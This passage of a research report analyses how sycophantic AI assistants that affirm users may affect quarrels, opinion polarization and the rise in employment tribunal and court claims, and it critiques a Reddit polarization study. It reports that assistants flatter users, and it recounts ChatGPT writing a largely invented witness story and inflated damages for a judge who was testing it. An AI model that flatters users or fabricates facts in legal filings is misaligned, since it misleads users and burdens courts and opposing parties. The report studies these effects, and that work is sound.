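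Of the quantities needed to estimate a society-wide effect, researchers have measured the effect per person best, but its size depends on what affirmation is compared with. In the live-chat experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people were about 0.25 standard deviations less willing to repair a conflict after the AI affirmed them than after it criticized them. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming AI with a neutral one and found that affirmation did not make people blame the other person more.

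There is much less evidence on how long the effects last. If each chat adds the same effect and a fraction r of the total remains by the next chat, the total levels off at 1/(1 − r) times the effect of one chat. In the experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, people kept about 11% of the warmth they had gained from talking to an AI opponent a week later. If affirmation faded as quickly, a year of weekly chats would move people only about 12% further than a single chat. If 90% of the effect remained each week, a year of chats would move them about ten times as far as one.

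The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues offers a hint about which case is more realistic. Participants felt more understood by the AI from session to session, but their mood and certainty after each chat stayed flat or declined slightly. They became more inclined to take problems to the AI early on, and remained so for all three weeks. So repeated affirmation did not make people steadily more certain, but it did seem to change where they went for advice. Because they used the AI throughout, the trial doesn't show which effects would remain after they stopped.

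Only mathematical models address whether the effects of affirmation spread from users to other people. Experiments have not compared affirming AI with the friend a user might otherwise have called. They have compared it only with neutral AI and, for economic decisions, with no AI.

### Illustration: averages and extremes

A small change in the average can come with a proportionally larger change at the extremes. Suppose hostility towards some group follows a bell curve, and affirmation raises it by 0.2 SD in a randomly chosen 10% of people. The average rises by only 0.02 SD, but the share of people more than 3 SD above the original average grows from 0.135% to 0.147%, an increase of about 9%. In a country of 100 million adults, the number of extremely hostile people would rise by about 12,000.

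A bell curve thins out quickly toward its tails. Almost twice as many people are above 2.8 SD as above 3 SD, so an upward shift of 0.2 SD nearly doubles the number above 3 SD in the group that receives it. Because that group is a tenth of the population, the total number above 3 SD rises by about 9%.

Affirmation might instead push people further in whichever direction they already lean. On a scale of support for rent caps, the same push would leave the average unchanged while the groups at both extremes grew by 9%. A survey that reported only average support would not show this change.

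Small shifts towards the middle would also reduce the number of people at the extremes. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, chatting with an ordinary assistant moved people on each side about 0.1 SD towards the other. If 10% of a population moved that far towards the middle, the share of people more than 3 SD from the middle would fall by about 3%.

This assumes that people near the extremes respond to affirmation as much as everyone else. They might respond less, because they are already certain, or more, because they ask an assistant about their grievance every night. Existing experiments can hardly settle this, since a random sample of 1,000 people would include only one or two who were that far above the average. Extreme scores on a questionnaire also don't measure behavior, and most people who are furious with landlords never act against one.

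### Illustration: two people in one quarrel

AI may affirm both people in a quarrel. Suppose that Dana and Lee each decide independently whether to make a first move towards peace, and that affirmation lowers each one's probability of doing so from 50% to 45%.

| Who gets affirmation | Neither makes a move | Both make a move |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25% | 25% |
| One of them | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Both of them | 30.25% | 20.25% |

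Suppose each person in a quarrel has a 50% chance of apologizing, independently of the other, and AI affirmation lowers that chance to 45%. If one apology is enough to end a quarrel, the share of quarrels that continue rises from 25% to about 30%. If both people must apologize, the share that end in repair falls from 25% to about 20%. In either case, making each person a tenth less likely to apologize changes the share by about a fifth.

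The drop to 45% is invented, because Cheng's live chat measured ratings and not how often people made a move.

If one person in ten consults an affirming AI, and people do so independently, both sides would consult one in only 1% of quarrels (the bottom row) and one side would in 18%. Across all quarrels, the share in which neither person makes a move would rise from 25% to 25.5%. The 1% figure is probably too low, because couples and flatmates tend to be close in age and may have similar habits.

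Even if both people in a conflict ask an assistant, they may not both hear that they are right. Klem and Peters gave the four chatbots 1,000 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides and asked for a one-word verdict on each post. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 43% of pairs on its website and 82% through the API, an exception to the general pattern. Naveed and Fain found a rate of about 25% for the small OpenAI model they tested. Such verdicts are a crude measure of what an assistant would tell someone over a long conversation, but these figures suggest that the answer depends heavily on which assistant people use and how they access it.

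An assistant that blames its user could help end a quarrel. Suppose Dana's assistant tells her that cutting off the wifi was unfair, which raises the chance that she tries to reconcile to 60%. Lee's assistant affirms him, which lowers his chance to 45%. Neither tries to reconcile in 22% of such quarrels, fewer than if neither had consulted an assistant.

The assumption that Dana and Lee act independently also matters. If Lee is waiting for a sign from Dana, her silence makes his more likely, and affirming her alone could do as much damage as affirming both. If he would welcome any friendly gesture, one person willing to reach out is enough, and affirmation does less harm.

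### Illustration: a network with an echo

People who disagree often talk again and influence each other's opinions. Opinion dynamics is the study of how this happens in groups, often using simple mathematical models. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) review many of these models in *Opinion dynamics*. In one of the oldest, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to. As long as everyone is connected, at least indirectly, they normally end up agreeing.

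An AI assistant can join this rule as one more voice:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − a) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + a × mᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, with each person's weights adding up to 1. The AI's view is mᵢ(t), and a is its weight.

Suppose Dana and Lee again rate who was to blame, from 0 (entirely Dana) to 10 (entirely Lee). Dana starts at 8 and Lee at 2. Each time they talk, they give 75% weight to their own view and 25% to the other's, which halves the gap between them. Now suppose each also consults an assistant and gives its answer half the total weight. The assistant might repeat the user's current view, or it might have memory and keep repeating the user's first view.

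| Round | Gap without AI | AI repeats current view | AI repeats first view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.0 |

An AI that repeats each person's current view slows agreement. If a round without AI multiplies the gap between Dana's and Lee's views by g (0.5 here), a round with it multiplies the gap by a + (1 − a)g, where a is the weight each gives the AI. With a also 0.5, that is 0.75. The multiplier stays below 1 as long as people give any weight to each other, so Dana and Lee still end up agreeing.

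If AI assistants keep repeating each person's first view, part of the disagreement remains for as long as people consult them. The gap settles at a/(1 − (1 − a)g) times its original size, which is two thirds in this example, with Dana at 7 and Lee at 3. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen described the same mathematics in 1990, but in their model the pull towards the first opinion comes from the person's own stubbornness. An assistant that remembers Dana's first complaint could have the same effect even if Dana isn't stubborn.

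The gap doesn't grow in either case, and would grow only if the AI exaggerated. With these weights, the AI would have to place each user more than one and a half times as far from the midpoint as they placed themselves, so it would have to tell Dana that the blame was above 9.5. An assistant might do this by supplying new arguments for her side, but not just by agreeing with her.

The model also assumes that Dana and Lee keep talking. If an affirming chat with her assistant leaves Dana feeling no need to talk to Lee, their views stop moving closer together, whatever the assistant says about the guest.

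### Published models of people who consult AI

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes a larger model of this kind. It simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. People's values move towards those of their neighbours, towards whatever suits their circumstances, and towards the assistant's estimate of their values. The assistant keeps updating that estimate but lags behind, so it falls somewhere between an assistant that repeats a person's current view and one that repeats their first view.

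If circumstances stay the same, the assistant's picture of the user eventually catches up and its pull disappears, so people end up with the same values they would have had without it. If circumstances keep changing at a steady rate, the lag never goes away. For one user with no neighbours, the researchers' formula with its default settings puts a person with an assistant twice as far behind events as a person without one. In a quarrel, if Lee slowly became more considerate, Dana's opinion of him would trail further behind his behaviour because her assistant was still working from last month's complaints.

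In this model, people normally use an assistant less when its picture of them is out of date, but sycophancy hides the mismatch. With the default settings, a mismatch of 0.5 on the model's scale cuts use to 29% of the time. If sycophancy hides four fifths of the penalty for that mismatch, use stays at 78%. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which a user and an assistant stay so close to each other that the user keeps relying on it while both fail to keep up with events. Sycophancy makes this trap harder to escape. The researchers assumed their settings rather than estimating them from data, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but gives little idea of how large it would be.

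Many other papers combine AI with opinion dynamics but study networks in which every member is an AI agent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) examines how such agents come to hold similar opinions, and *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) examines how they polarize. These simulations help explain how teams of AI agents behave, but they are poor evidence about people. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites earlier work in which agents told to argue for a viewpoint drifted back towards the model's own biases. If an agent playing Dana calms down after ten rounds, the change may reflect those biases rather than how a person would react.

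### Friends who push back

Friends and mutual acquaintances counteract the echo. In the two-person example, suppose Dana and Lee each take half of the weight they gave to an assistant that repeats their first view and give it to a mutual friend who thinks they are equally to blame. The gap then settles at 2 instead of 4. If assistants replaced such friends, the gap would go back up to 4, even though the assistants' replies had not changed.

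*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a society in which everyone hears both a sycophantic AI, which reinforces a false belief, and their neighbours, who mostly share it. A few well-connected people, called teachers, learn the truth and pass it on. The simulated society eventually escapes the false belief if it has teachers, but otherwise stays stuck in it. If the teachers start out as wrong as everyone else, a few who learn quickly can do more to correct the belief than many who learn slowly.

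Much of this success is built into the model, because its teachers ignore what others think and their confidence in the truth grows without limit, so they always win given enough time. The model is more informative about how long this takes, which depends on how many connections the teachers have and how quickly they change their minds. A quarrel between flatmates may have only one potential teacher, such as a friend who knows them both, and she has to find out what happened before she can correct anyone.

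The effect is also limited because, at least in these models, an assistant pulls people towards their old views only while they keep consulting it. If Dana and Lee stopped asking their assistants but went on talking, the remaining gap of 4 would halve with each conversation, as it would have at the start.

### Will the same few models make people think alike?

Affirmation gives each user a different answer, but a few companies supply most of the assistants people use. If these assistants share a general outlook, consulting them could reduce polarization by making people's views more alike. This is the homogenization argument. In the two-person example, an assistant that gave Dana and Lee the same answer would shrink their gap from 6 to 1.5 in one round, compared with a gap of 3 if they only talked to each other.

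Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated 500 people who listen only to those with similar opinions, a rule that often splits a population into separate camps. Rodrigo then added an AI that reports the average opinion of the whole community. When everyone gave the AI's report some weight, even just 1%, all the camps merged. When people listened to the AI only if its report was close to their own view, separate camps often survived.

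People may well be selective in this way. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked to AI assistants with various opinions. Participants preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy and persuasive. An assistant that adapts to its user would also give Dana and Lee different answers, which removes the shared influence that the homogenization argument relies on.

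AI models can shift the posts they edit in similar directions without changing which side the writers take. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues asked nine models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics without changing the meaning. The models tended to lean in similar directions. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism on average, even when the researchers counted only edited posts that stayed on the writer's side.

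Tsirtsis and colleagues then added this slant to Friedkin and Johnsen's model, where it acts like an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion whom everyone hears. Readers respond to the edited posts and write their own, which the AI also edits, so the slant can grow as it spreads. If people give their original opinion 10% weight and the AI moves each post 10% of the way towards its own view, the eventual shift under the researchers' formula is 4.7 times the slant from one round of editing. If people give their original opinion 50% weight instead, the shift is slightly smaller than the slant from one round. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial slant.

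This is the clearest estimate of spillovers so far, but it applies to a slant that everyone shares. Affirmation pushes opponents in opposite directions, and conversation between them then partly cancels the effect. Suppose that Dana and Lee give 20% weight to their original opinions and average the rest as before. An AI that pushes both in the same direction by 0.1 points a round eventually moves each of them by 0.5 points. If it pushes them in opposite directions, each moves by less than 0.2 points. But if Dana mostly talks to like-minded tenants, and their assistants all affirm the same complaint about landlords, the whole group is pushed in the same direction, and the effect can grow within it as the editing slant did.

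There is some evidence of homogenization outside models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) analyzed real ChatGPT conversations and found that the range of concepts in people's messages dropped after new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. The paper interprets this as a sign of a feedback loop between people and AI. However, people may instead have started using the new versions for a narrower set of tasks, and the range of concepts in their messages isn't the same as the range of opinions in a society.

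If views do become more alike, they won't necessarily become more accurate. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add to DeGroot's model a single shared AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. Everyone still ends up agreeing, but the AI may give some groups' beliefs too much weight. If it updates quickly, it also learns from opinions it has already influenced. Several local sources that each specialize in one topic do better in this model, partly because an error in one doesn't automatically spread to the others.

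In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of chatbot research, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) treat echo chambers and homogenization as related harms of getting every answer from a single voice. The two can occur together because an assistant's general principles and its judgment of a particular case have different sources. Two voters who ask about rent caps may hear much the same arguments, which could bring them closer together. Dana and Lee might also hear the same two principles, that a flatmate should ask before having a guest to stay and that nobody should cut off a flatmate's internet. Each could agree with both and still remember mainly the one the other broke.

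## From grievance to complaint or lawsuit

Most quarrels leave no record, but tribunals and courts count those that become formal complaints or lawsuits. In several countries, these counts have risen steeply since chatbots became popular. Some of the additional claimants may be more confident because an AI assistant agreed with them, while others may have needed only help with the paperwork.

### Naming, blaming and claiming

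Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from a bad experience to a dispute into three stages. *Social psychology and the emergence of disputes* summarizes them as follows:

- naming: seeing an experience as an injury
- blaming: deciding that someone is responsible for the injury and ought to put it right
- claiming: demanding that they do so

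Suppose Dana works in a clothes shop. Five evenings a week she clocks off and then spends 20 minutes counting the till. Over a year this comes to about 80 hours of unpaid work, or two full-time weeks, but she has always thought of it as part of the job.

If a shop worker asks an assistant how to count a till faster and mentions that she does it after clocking off, the assistant may point out that her employer should probably be paying her. That information lets her recognize that she has been wronged. Affirmation could have the opposite effect. If she writes that she doesn't mind staying late because she wants to be a good colleague, an affirming assistant may praise her team spirit, and she will keep working unpaid.

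Next Dana has to decide whose fault it is. It could be her manager's, the head office's for setting the hours, or partly her own for never asking. Her message to the assistant probably already blames someone. If she writes that her manager is exploiting her because she is too soft to say no, an affirming assistant will agree, although the manager may not know that Dana clocks off first. She now has a grievance.

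Finally, Dana can ask for the money. An assistant can write her a letter in seconds, with references to employment law and a deadline for payment, and can also tell her that her case is strong. If the manager refuses to pay, she can take the claim to a tribunal.

Felstiner and colleagues describe all three stages as subjective and unstable. People can change their minds about what happened or who caused it, so a few sentences from an adviser could matter at any point.

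### What the counts show

The most detailed figures come from American federal courts. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3% of cases, a share that barely changed from year to year. Since then it has averaged 16.9%, reaching 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. Plaintiffs without lawyers now file about 6,400 cases a quarter, up from 4,200, while the number of cases filed by lawyers has fallen slightly.

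The rise was uneven. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 28% to 36%. In labour cases, which include unpaid wage claims like Dana's, it rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and in immigration cases it fell.

In Australia, the Fair Work Commission deals with disputes over dismissal and other workplace rights. It received a record 44,075 applications in the year to June 2025 and almost as many in the following ten months (Fair Work Commission, *Changes to processes, systems and information*, 2026). In *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note* (2026), the Commission's president, Justice Hatcher, expected its workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, but he writes that they stopped doing so at about the time chatbots arrived. He infers that AI is the main cause of the growth.

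The Commission also hired a consultancy, Pivot, to study how people use AI in their cases. Pivot surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (the other side in a case, usually an employer). About 40% of the applicants had used AI to prepare or manage their case, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). Members of the Commission thought they had seen signs of AI use by one or both sides in 50 to 75% of their recent cases.

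These figures make it unlikely that AI caused all of the growth. The Commission's caseload has grown by about 70% in three years, so about 41% of today's cases are additional. That almost equals the share of applicants who said they used AI. AI could explain the whole increase only if nearly all of those applicants would not have claimed without it, and some of them must have been planning to claim anyway. AI would explain half the increase if about half of them would not have claimed without it. This comparison is rough because the caseload includes other kinds of case and some applicants may not have admitted to using AI.

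British employment tribunals received 50,000 single claims (those brought by one person) in the year to March 2026, according to Workplace Journal's *Employment tribunal caseload hits record high in 2025/26* (2026). Thorntons' *Latest Employment Tribunal Statistics* (2026) puts the increase from the year before at 39%. In late 2025 single claims were at their highest level since 2012/13, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, so tribunals had seen similar numbers long before ChatGPT. The ministry recorded slightly fewer single claims between April and June 2026 than in the previous quarter, but more than in the same quarter of 2025.

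Applications for interim relief, an order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing, have risen more sharply. There used to be about 20 a year in total, but most tribunal offices now receive about that many every month, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. The presidents of the British tribunals think AI is "likely behind" this rise, as well as more complex claims and inflated estimates of what claimants are owed.

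Nobody publishes a count of the grievances that employees raise inside companies. One Australian employer told Pivot that its contested dismissals had risen almost tenfold since early 2024 and blamed AI, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). One employer's experience is weak evidence, however. Complaints to ombudsmen are also hard to interpret. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service received about 306,000 in the year to March 2025, roughly 50% more than the year before, but much of that rise came from a dispute over car loan commissions.

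### Cheaper claims or surer claimants

Hatcher once told ChatGPT that he had been dismissed and gave it a few basic facts. In less than ten minutes he had an application ready to file and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story". ChatGPT also suggested he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000, as Dynamic Business (2026) reports. In one conversation, AI made a claim easier to write and gave the claimant a reason to feel confident about it.

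Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) describes research by Pivot that identifies two separate ways AI increases claims. AI removes administrative and emotional barriers that used to make some people give up before applying. It also assesses their prospects, which makes them more confident about going ahead. Only the second of these involves affirmation.

A simple model shows why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose people make a claim when the award multiplied by their estimated chance of winning is more than the cost of claiming, with time and worry counted in money. If the award is 10,000 and the cost is 3,000, they claim when they think their chance of winning is above 30%.

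If AI cuts the cost to 1,000, everyone with a chance above 10% will claim. If AI instead leaves the cost at 3,000 but makes people overrate their chances by 20 percentage points, someone with a real chance of just over 10% will think it is just over 30% and will also claim. Both changes add the same claimants, those with a real chance between 10% and 30%, so they raise the number of claims and lower the success rate by the same amounts.

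These people behave differently after filing. A claimant who knows her chance of winning is about 10% should be willing to settle for about 1,000. If she thinks it is 30%, she will want about 3,000. An employer who judges the case correctly will offer up to 1,000 plus whatever it would save by avoiding a hearing. The two can't settle if the difference of 2,000 is more than their combined savings from avoiding one.

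| What to measure | If claims are mainly cheaper | If claimants are mainly surer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Probably falls | Probably falls |
| Sum demanded to settle a case of a given strength | Changes little | Rises |
| Claimants who withdraw when the case gets harder | More | Fewer |
| Where claims rise most | Where claiming takes a lot of writing | Also where a short form is enough |

Cohen-Sasson's study mostly provides the first of these measures. To find complaints that AI had probably helped write, he scored 12,842 complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers on three features of style: even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of filling in a court form, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

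These complaints cited more law than other recent ones, but of the cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. The flagged cases also more often ended before the defendant had answered. Among the few cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged ones and 8.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may make complaints sound more professional without improving the case, that easier drafting may lead people to file weaker cases, or that sycophancy may make people overconfident. He writes that his study can't separate these explanations. His dismissal figures leave out settlements and voluntary withdrawals, which would have been the most useful evidence. Many recent cases are also still open, and the scores would miss people who asked AI for advice but wrote the complaint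 themselves.

Evidence from Australia points more directly towards overconfidence. Pivot distinguished careful users, who check what AI tells them and ask it to argue against their case, from "GenAI-dependent" users, who accept its answers at face value. The dependent users tended to bring weaker claims and expect larger settlements. However, people who believe whatever a chatbot tells them may have had unrealistic hopes before they consulted one.

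The British presidents blame AI for inflated estimates of what claimants are owed. These estimates are also consistent with claimants having become more confident of winning, but an assistant that can list every possible loss for free would add items to these estimates even for someone realistic about their chances.

Settlement rates are also hard to interpret. The law firm DAC Beachcroft attributes the fall in Britain's settlement rate to a backlog at Acas, the public conciliation service. In Australia, conciliation resolves more than 90% of matters without a decision, according to HRD's *Surging Fair Work claims leave employers at a disadvantage*. Success rates there therefore cover only the small remainder, and settlement amounts would be more informative.

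Fees don't always screen out weak claims. In 2013 the British government began charging fees for employment tribunal claims, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. When the Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017, it noted that the share of claims that succeeded had not gone up. The fees seem to have put off people with good cases at least as often as people with bad ones. If making complaints easier to draft works like removing a fee, the average claim should not get much weaker. A clear drop in quality would then be some evidence of overconfidence. But willingness to write a complaint may depend more on how strongly someone believes in the case than willingness to pay a fee does.

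Better data may come from Australia. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose this and explain how they used it. The Commission could compare how often applicants settle or withdraw when they used AI only for drafting and when they also asked it about their chances. A randomized test would be more convincing, because these groups will differ in other ways. The Commission's website already suggests prompts for people who use AI. The Commission could show a random half of visitors a prompt that asks for the employer's side, then compare how many people in each half apply, settle or withdraw.

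### When more claims are good

A rise in claims is bad only if people were already making enough of them. Felstiner and colleagues argued that the disputes that come to light are a tiny fraction of those that could have arisen. They thought studying the earlier stages of disputes could show whether American society has too little conflict.

Even Hatcher, whose Commission is struggling with the extra work, sees a benefit, because a chatbot can tell a dismissed worker within minutes that the Commission exists and that she has 21 days to apply. He called this "a win in terms of access to justice", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

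In the American data, 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others, so habitual litigants don't seem to explain the rise. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who can't afford to pay, fell from 42% to 36%. Cohen-Sasson takes this as a sign that the poorest are not the main beneficiaries. But the total grew so much that these shares imply an increase in such cases, from about 1,800 to about 2,300 a quarter.

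More people can also win even if the success rate drops. Suppose 1,000 claims reach a judgment and 8% succeed. If the number of claims rises to 1,500 and the success rate falls to 6%, 90 people win instead of 80, but 1,410 lose instead of 920. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the wrongs behind the extra wins were and how much the extra losses burdened both sides. Cohen-Sasson adds that some people value being heard even if they lose.

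This is mainly an argument for easier drafting and accurate information. Affirmation helps people who underrate their case. In the model above, a worker who has a 60% chance of winning but thinks it is 20% will not bring a claim, but she will if an assistant raises her estimate to 40%. If timid people with good cases outnumber confident people with bad ones, affirmation could increase the share of claims that have merit. Researchers have not measured which group is larger among people who ask AI about their grievances.

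The same argument applies outside work. A woman whose partner checks her phone and controls her money may have heard for years that she is oversensitive. An assistant that tells her she has good reason to be worried affirms her without being sycophantic, because a fair outsider would agree. If this helps her leave, a statistician would count any resulting separation and court case as more conflict, even though her life had become safer.

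But an assistant that affirms everyone will also tell her partner that he is right to want to know where she has been. If she writes that she keeps provoking him, it may agree. Affirmation helps her only if she already suspects that he is at fault, whereas a frank assessment could help her even if she blames herself.

### What would count as harm

Affirmation does harm here if it leads to more unfounded claims, meaning ones that a fair outsider who had heard both sides would reject, or if it makes disputes last longer and end worse. The total number of claims doesn't measure either harm. Dismissals are only a rough guide to unfounded claims, because a court may dismiss a valid claim that was filed too late or in the wrong place.

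Unfounded claims also harm people with good ones by making them wait longer. British employment tribunals closed 26,000 single claims in the year to March 2026 and still had 64,000 open, about two and a half years' work at that pace. AI is only part of the reason. Tribunals closed 12% fewer claims than the year before, and the backlog would have grown by about 10,000 even if the number of new claims had not risen. Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) reports that the Work Rights Centre, a charity, also found that an unprecedented surge in claims was not the cause.

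Affirmation could prolong a dispute after a claim is filed. Australian conciliators told Pivot about applicants who returned from a break with a different position and more professional language, which suggests that they had consulted an AI. A case that was about to settle may go on for months if the AI's advice is to hold out for more, or end that afternoon if its advice is that the offer is fair.

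Even a valid claim can end badly. If the first thing Dana's manager hears about the till is a three-page letter citing case law, the manager may pass it to a lawyer and from then on communicate with Dana only in writing. Dana could win her two weeks' pay but no longer want to work there. If she had raised the problem at the end of a shift, the manager might have paid her and let her count the till before clocking off.

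## Which indicators would show an effect early

Tribunal and court figures cover only the disputes that people take to an authority. The main attempt so far to detect a broader effect of AI is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), which examined 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It reports that after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments became more conservative, while hostility fell.

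The study's two findings imply that AI increased issue polarization and reduced hostility within three months, but the first is probably a statistical artefact and the second has other plausible explanations. The study is still worth examining closely because anyone who looks for an early effect in public data will face the same problems.

### How the Reddit study worked

The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group or period with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose one city gets a franker assistant in March, and complaints between flatmates fall from 100 a month to 85. In a similar city that keeps the old assistant, they fall from 100 to 95. Complaints in the first city would probably have fallen by 5 anyway, so the estimated effect of the franker assistant is a reduction of 10 a month. This estimate is valid only if complaints in both cities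 would have changed by the same amount without the franker assistant.

Wang and colleagues measured how r/politics changed from the three months before 30 November 2022 to the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months of 2021–22.

The researchers measured political slant by vocabulary. Phrases that Democrats used more often in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence", moved a comment's score toward −1 (liberal), and phrases that Republicans used more often, such as "gas prices", moved it toward +1 (conservative). The researchers then classed each commenter as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by the average score of their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

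Relative to the control year, liberal-leaning authors' comments became 0.0030 more liberal and conservative-leaning authors' comments became 0.0026 more conservative. Both shifts are less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They would still move the median comment on each side into the most extreme 30%, which is why the paper calls them substantial. But at least half of all comments on the forum score exactly zero, so even a tiny shift moves a comment past many others.

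### A drift back to the average

The researchers classified users over a period that includes all of September to November 2021, which is also the "before" period of the control year. Suppose a user who rarely writes anything partisan complains about gas prices in October 2021. That comment gets her classified as "conservative-leaning" and also raises her "before" score. In December she returns to her usual subjects, and her score drops to about zero. Her politics haven't changed. She was classified at an unusual moment, and her later comments were closer to her average, a pattern called regression to the mean.

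Most of this drift towards the centre was over by the autumn of 2022. If the release year had no such drift, subtracting the control year's drift from it would produce an apparent move away from the centre, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

Adding up the coefficients in Wang and colleagues' main table provides a check, though they don't interpret their results this way. The figures below show each group's average slant relative to its own level in autumn 2021.

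| Authors and year | September–November | December–February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning, 2021–22 | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0029 |
| Liberal-leaning, 2022–23 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 | −0.0001 |
| Conservative-leaning, 2021–22 | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| Conservative-leaning, 2022–23 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 | −0.0003 |

In the year of ChatGPT's release, both groups barely changed, and the gap between them did not widen. Nearly all of the reported effect comes from the control year, when ChatGPT did not exist. The paper itself describes the result as "a relative deviation from the baseline trend rather than an absolute divergence".

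Their own checks also fit this explanation. When they ran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they got nearly the opposite of the main result, with liberals becoming less liberal by 0.0033 and conservatives less conservative by 0.0030. As they say, this is evidence against a general trend towards polarization. But it also shows that 2021–22 was the unusual year, since neither group had moved by more than 0.0003 in the winter before.

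Another check moved the release date to 30 May 2022, so the control year's dividing line fell around 30 May 2021, just before the classification period began. At that point, liberal-leaning authors became more liberal by 0.0033 and conservative-leaning authors became more conservative by 0.0018. Authors therefore seem to become more partisan when the classification period starts and less partisan when it ends.

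The reported effect was about four times as large among people who commented less often. The researchers suggest that these people relied more on AI. But an average of only a few comments is also more likely to be extreme by chance, so it tends to move further back toward the mean. The effect was largest among the most extreme third of commenters on each side, where regression to the mean should be strongest. In all of these subgroups, slant changed by no more than 0.0004 in the release year.

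*Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching groups on their past outcomes reduces bias in some settings but creates it in others, through regression to the mean. Wang's team sorted authors instead of matching them, but the mechanism is the same. Classifying each year's authors by what they wrote the previous spring would be a simple fix, because regression to the mean would then be about equal in both years and cancel out.

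The measure of slant is also weak. The researchers compared it with seven AI classifiers of political text, and none explained more than 0.1% of its variation. The measure also attributes 3.5 million comments to conservative-leaning authors and only 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, although the forum has a reputation for leaning left.

### Why hostility may have fallen

Regression to the mean doesn't explain the fall in hostility, because the researchers didn't sort commenters by how hostile they were. Hostility also fell in the release year, by about 0.03 SD on a score that measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate".

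But the United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022. The "before" period therefore covered most of an election campaign, while the same months of 2021 had no national election. People may have calmed down after the vote. The paper's checks with false release dates cover only slant, not hostility, so they can't rule this out.

Hostility can also fall without a fall in affective polarization. Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals, which looks like a change in the forum's general tone. Comments that the researchers classed as human-written also became less hostile. Wang's team suggests that people adapted to politer AI comments, but the same result would appear if AI had nothing to do with it.

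### Which comments did AI write?

Wang and colleagues also propose a mechanism, which they describe as a kind of sycophancy. They report that comments written with AI were more likely than others to echo the politics of the post they answered. Measuring this requires knowing which comments were written with AI.

The researchers used a detector that OpenAI built in 2019 for GPT-2. It gave the average comment a 28.6% probability of being human, although about three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT's release. A comment whose author said ChatGPT had written it scored 13%, only slightly below the median of 16.5%. The researchers classed the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted.

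That share is far higher than other estimates. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) found in *Machines in the Crowd?* that machine-written comments on r/politics peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. They deliberately used a strict threshold and looked only at long comments, so the true share may have been higher, but probably not 30%. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that AI text on Reddit increased after ChatGPT's release but remained less common than on Medium and Quora. Its detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit text even in the months before the release, which was below its normal false-positive rate.

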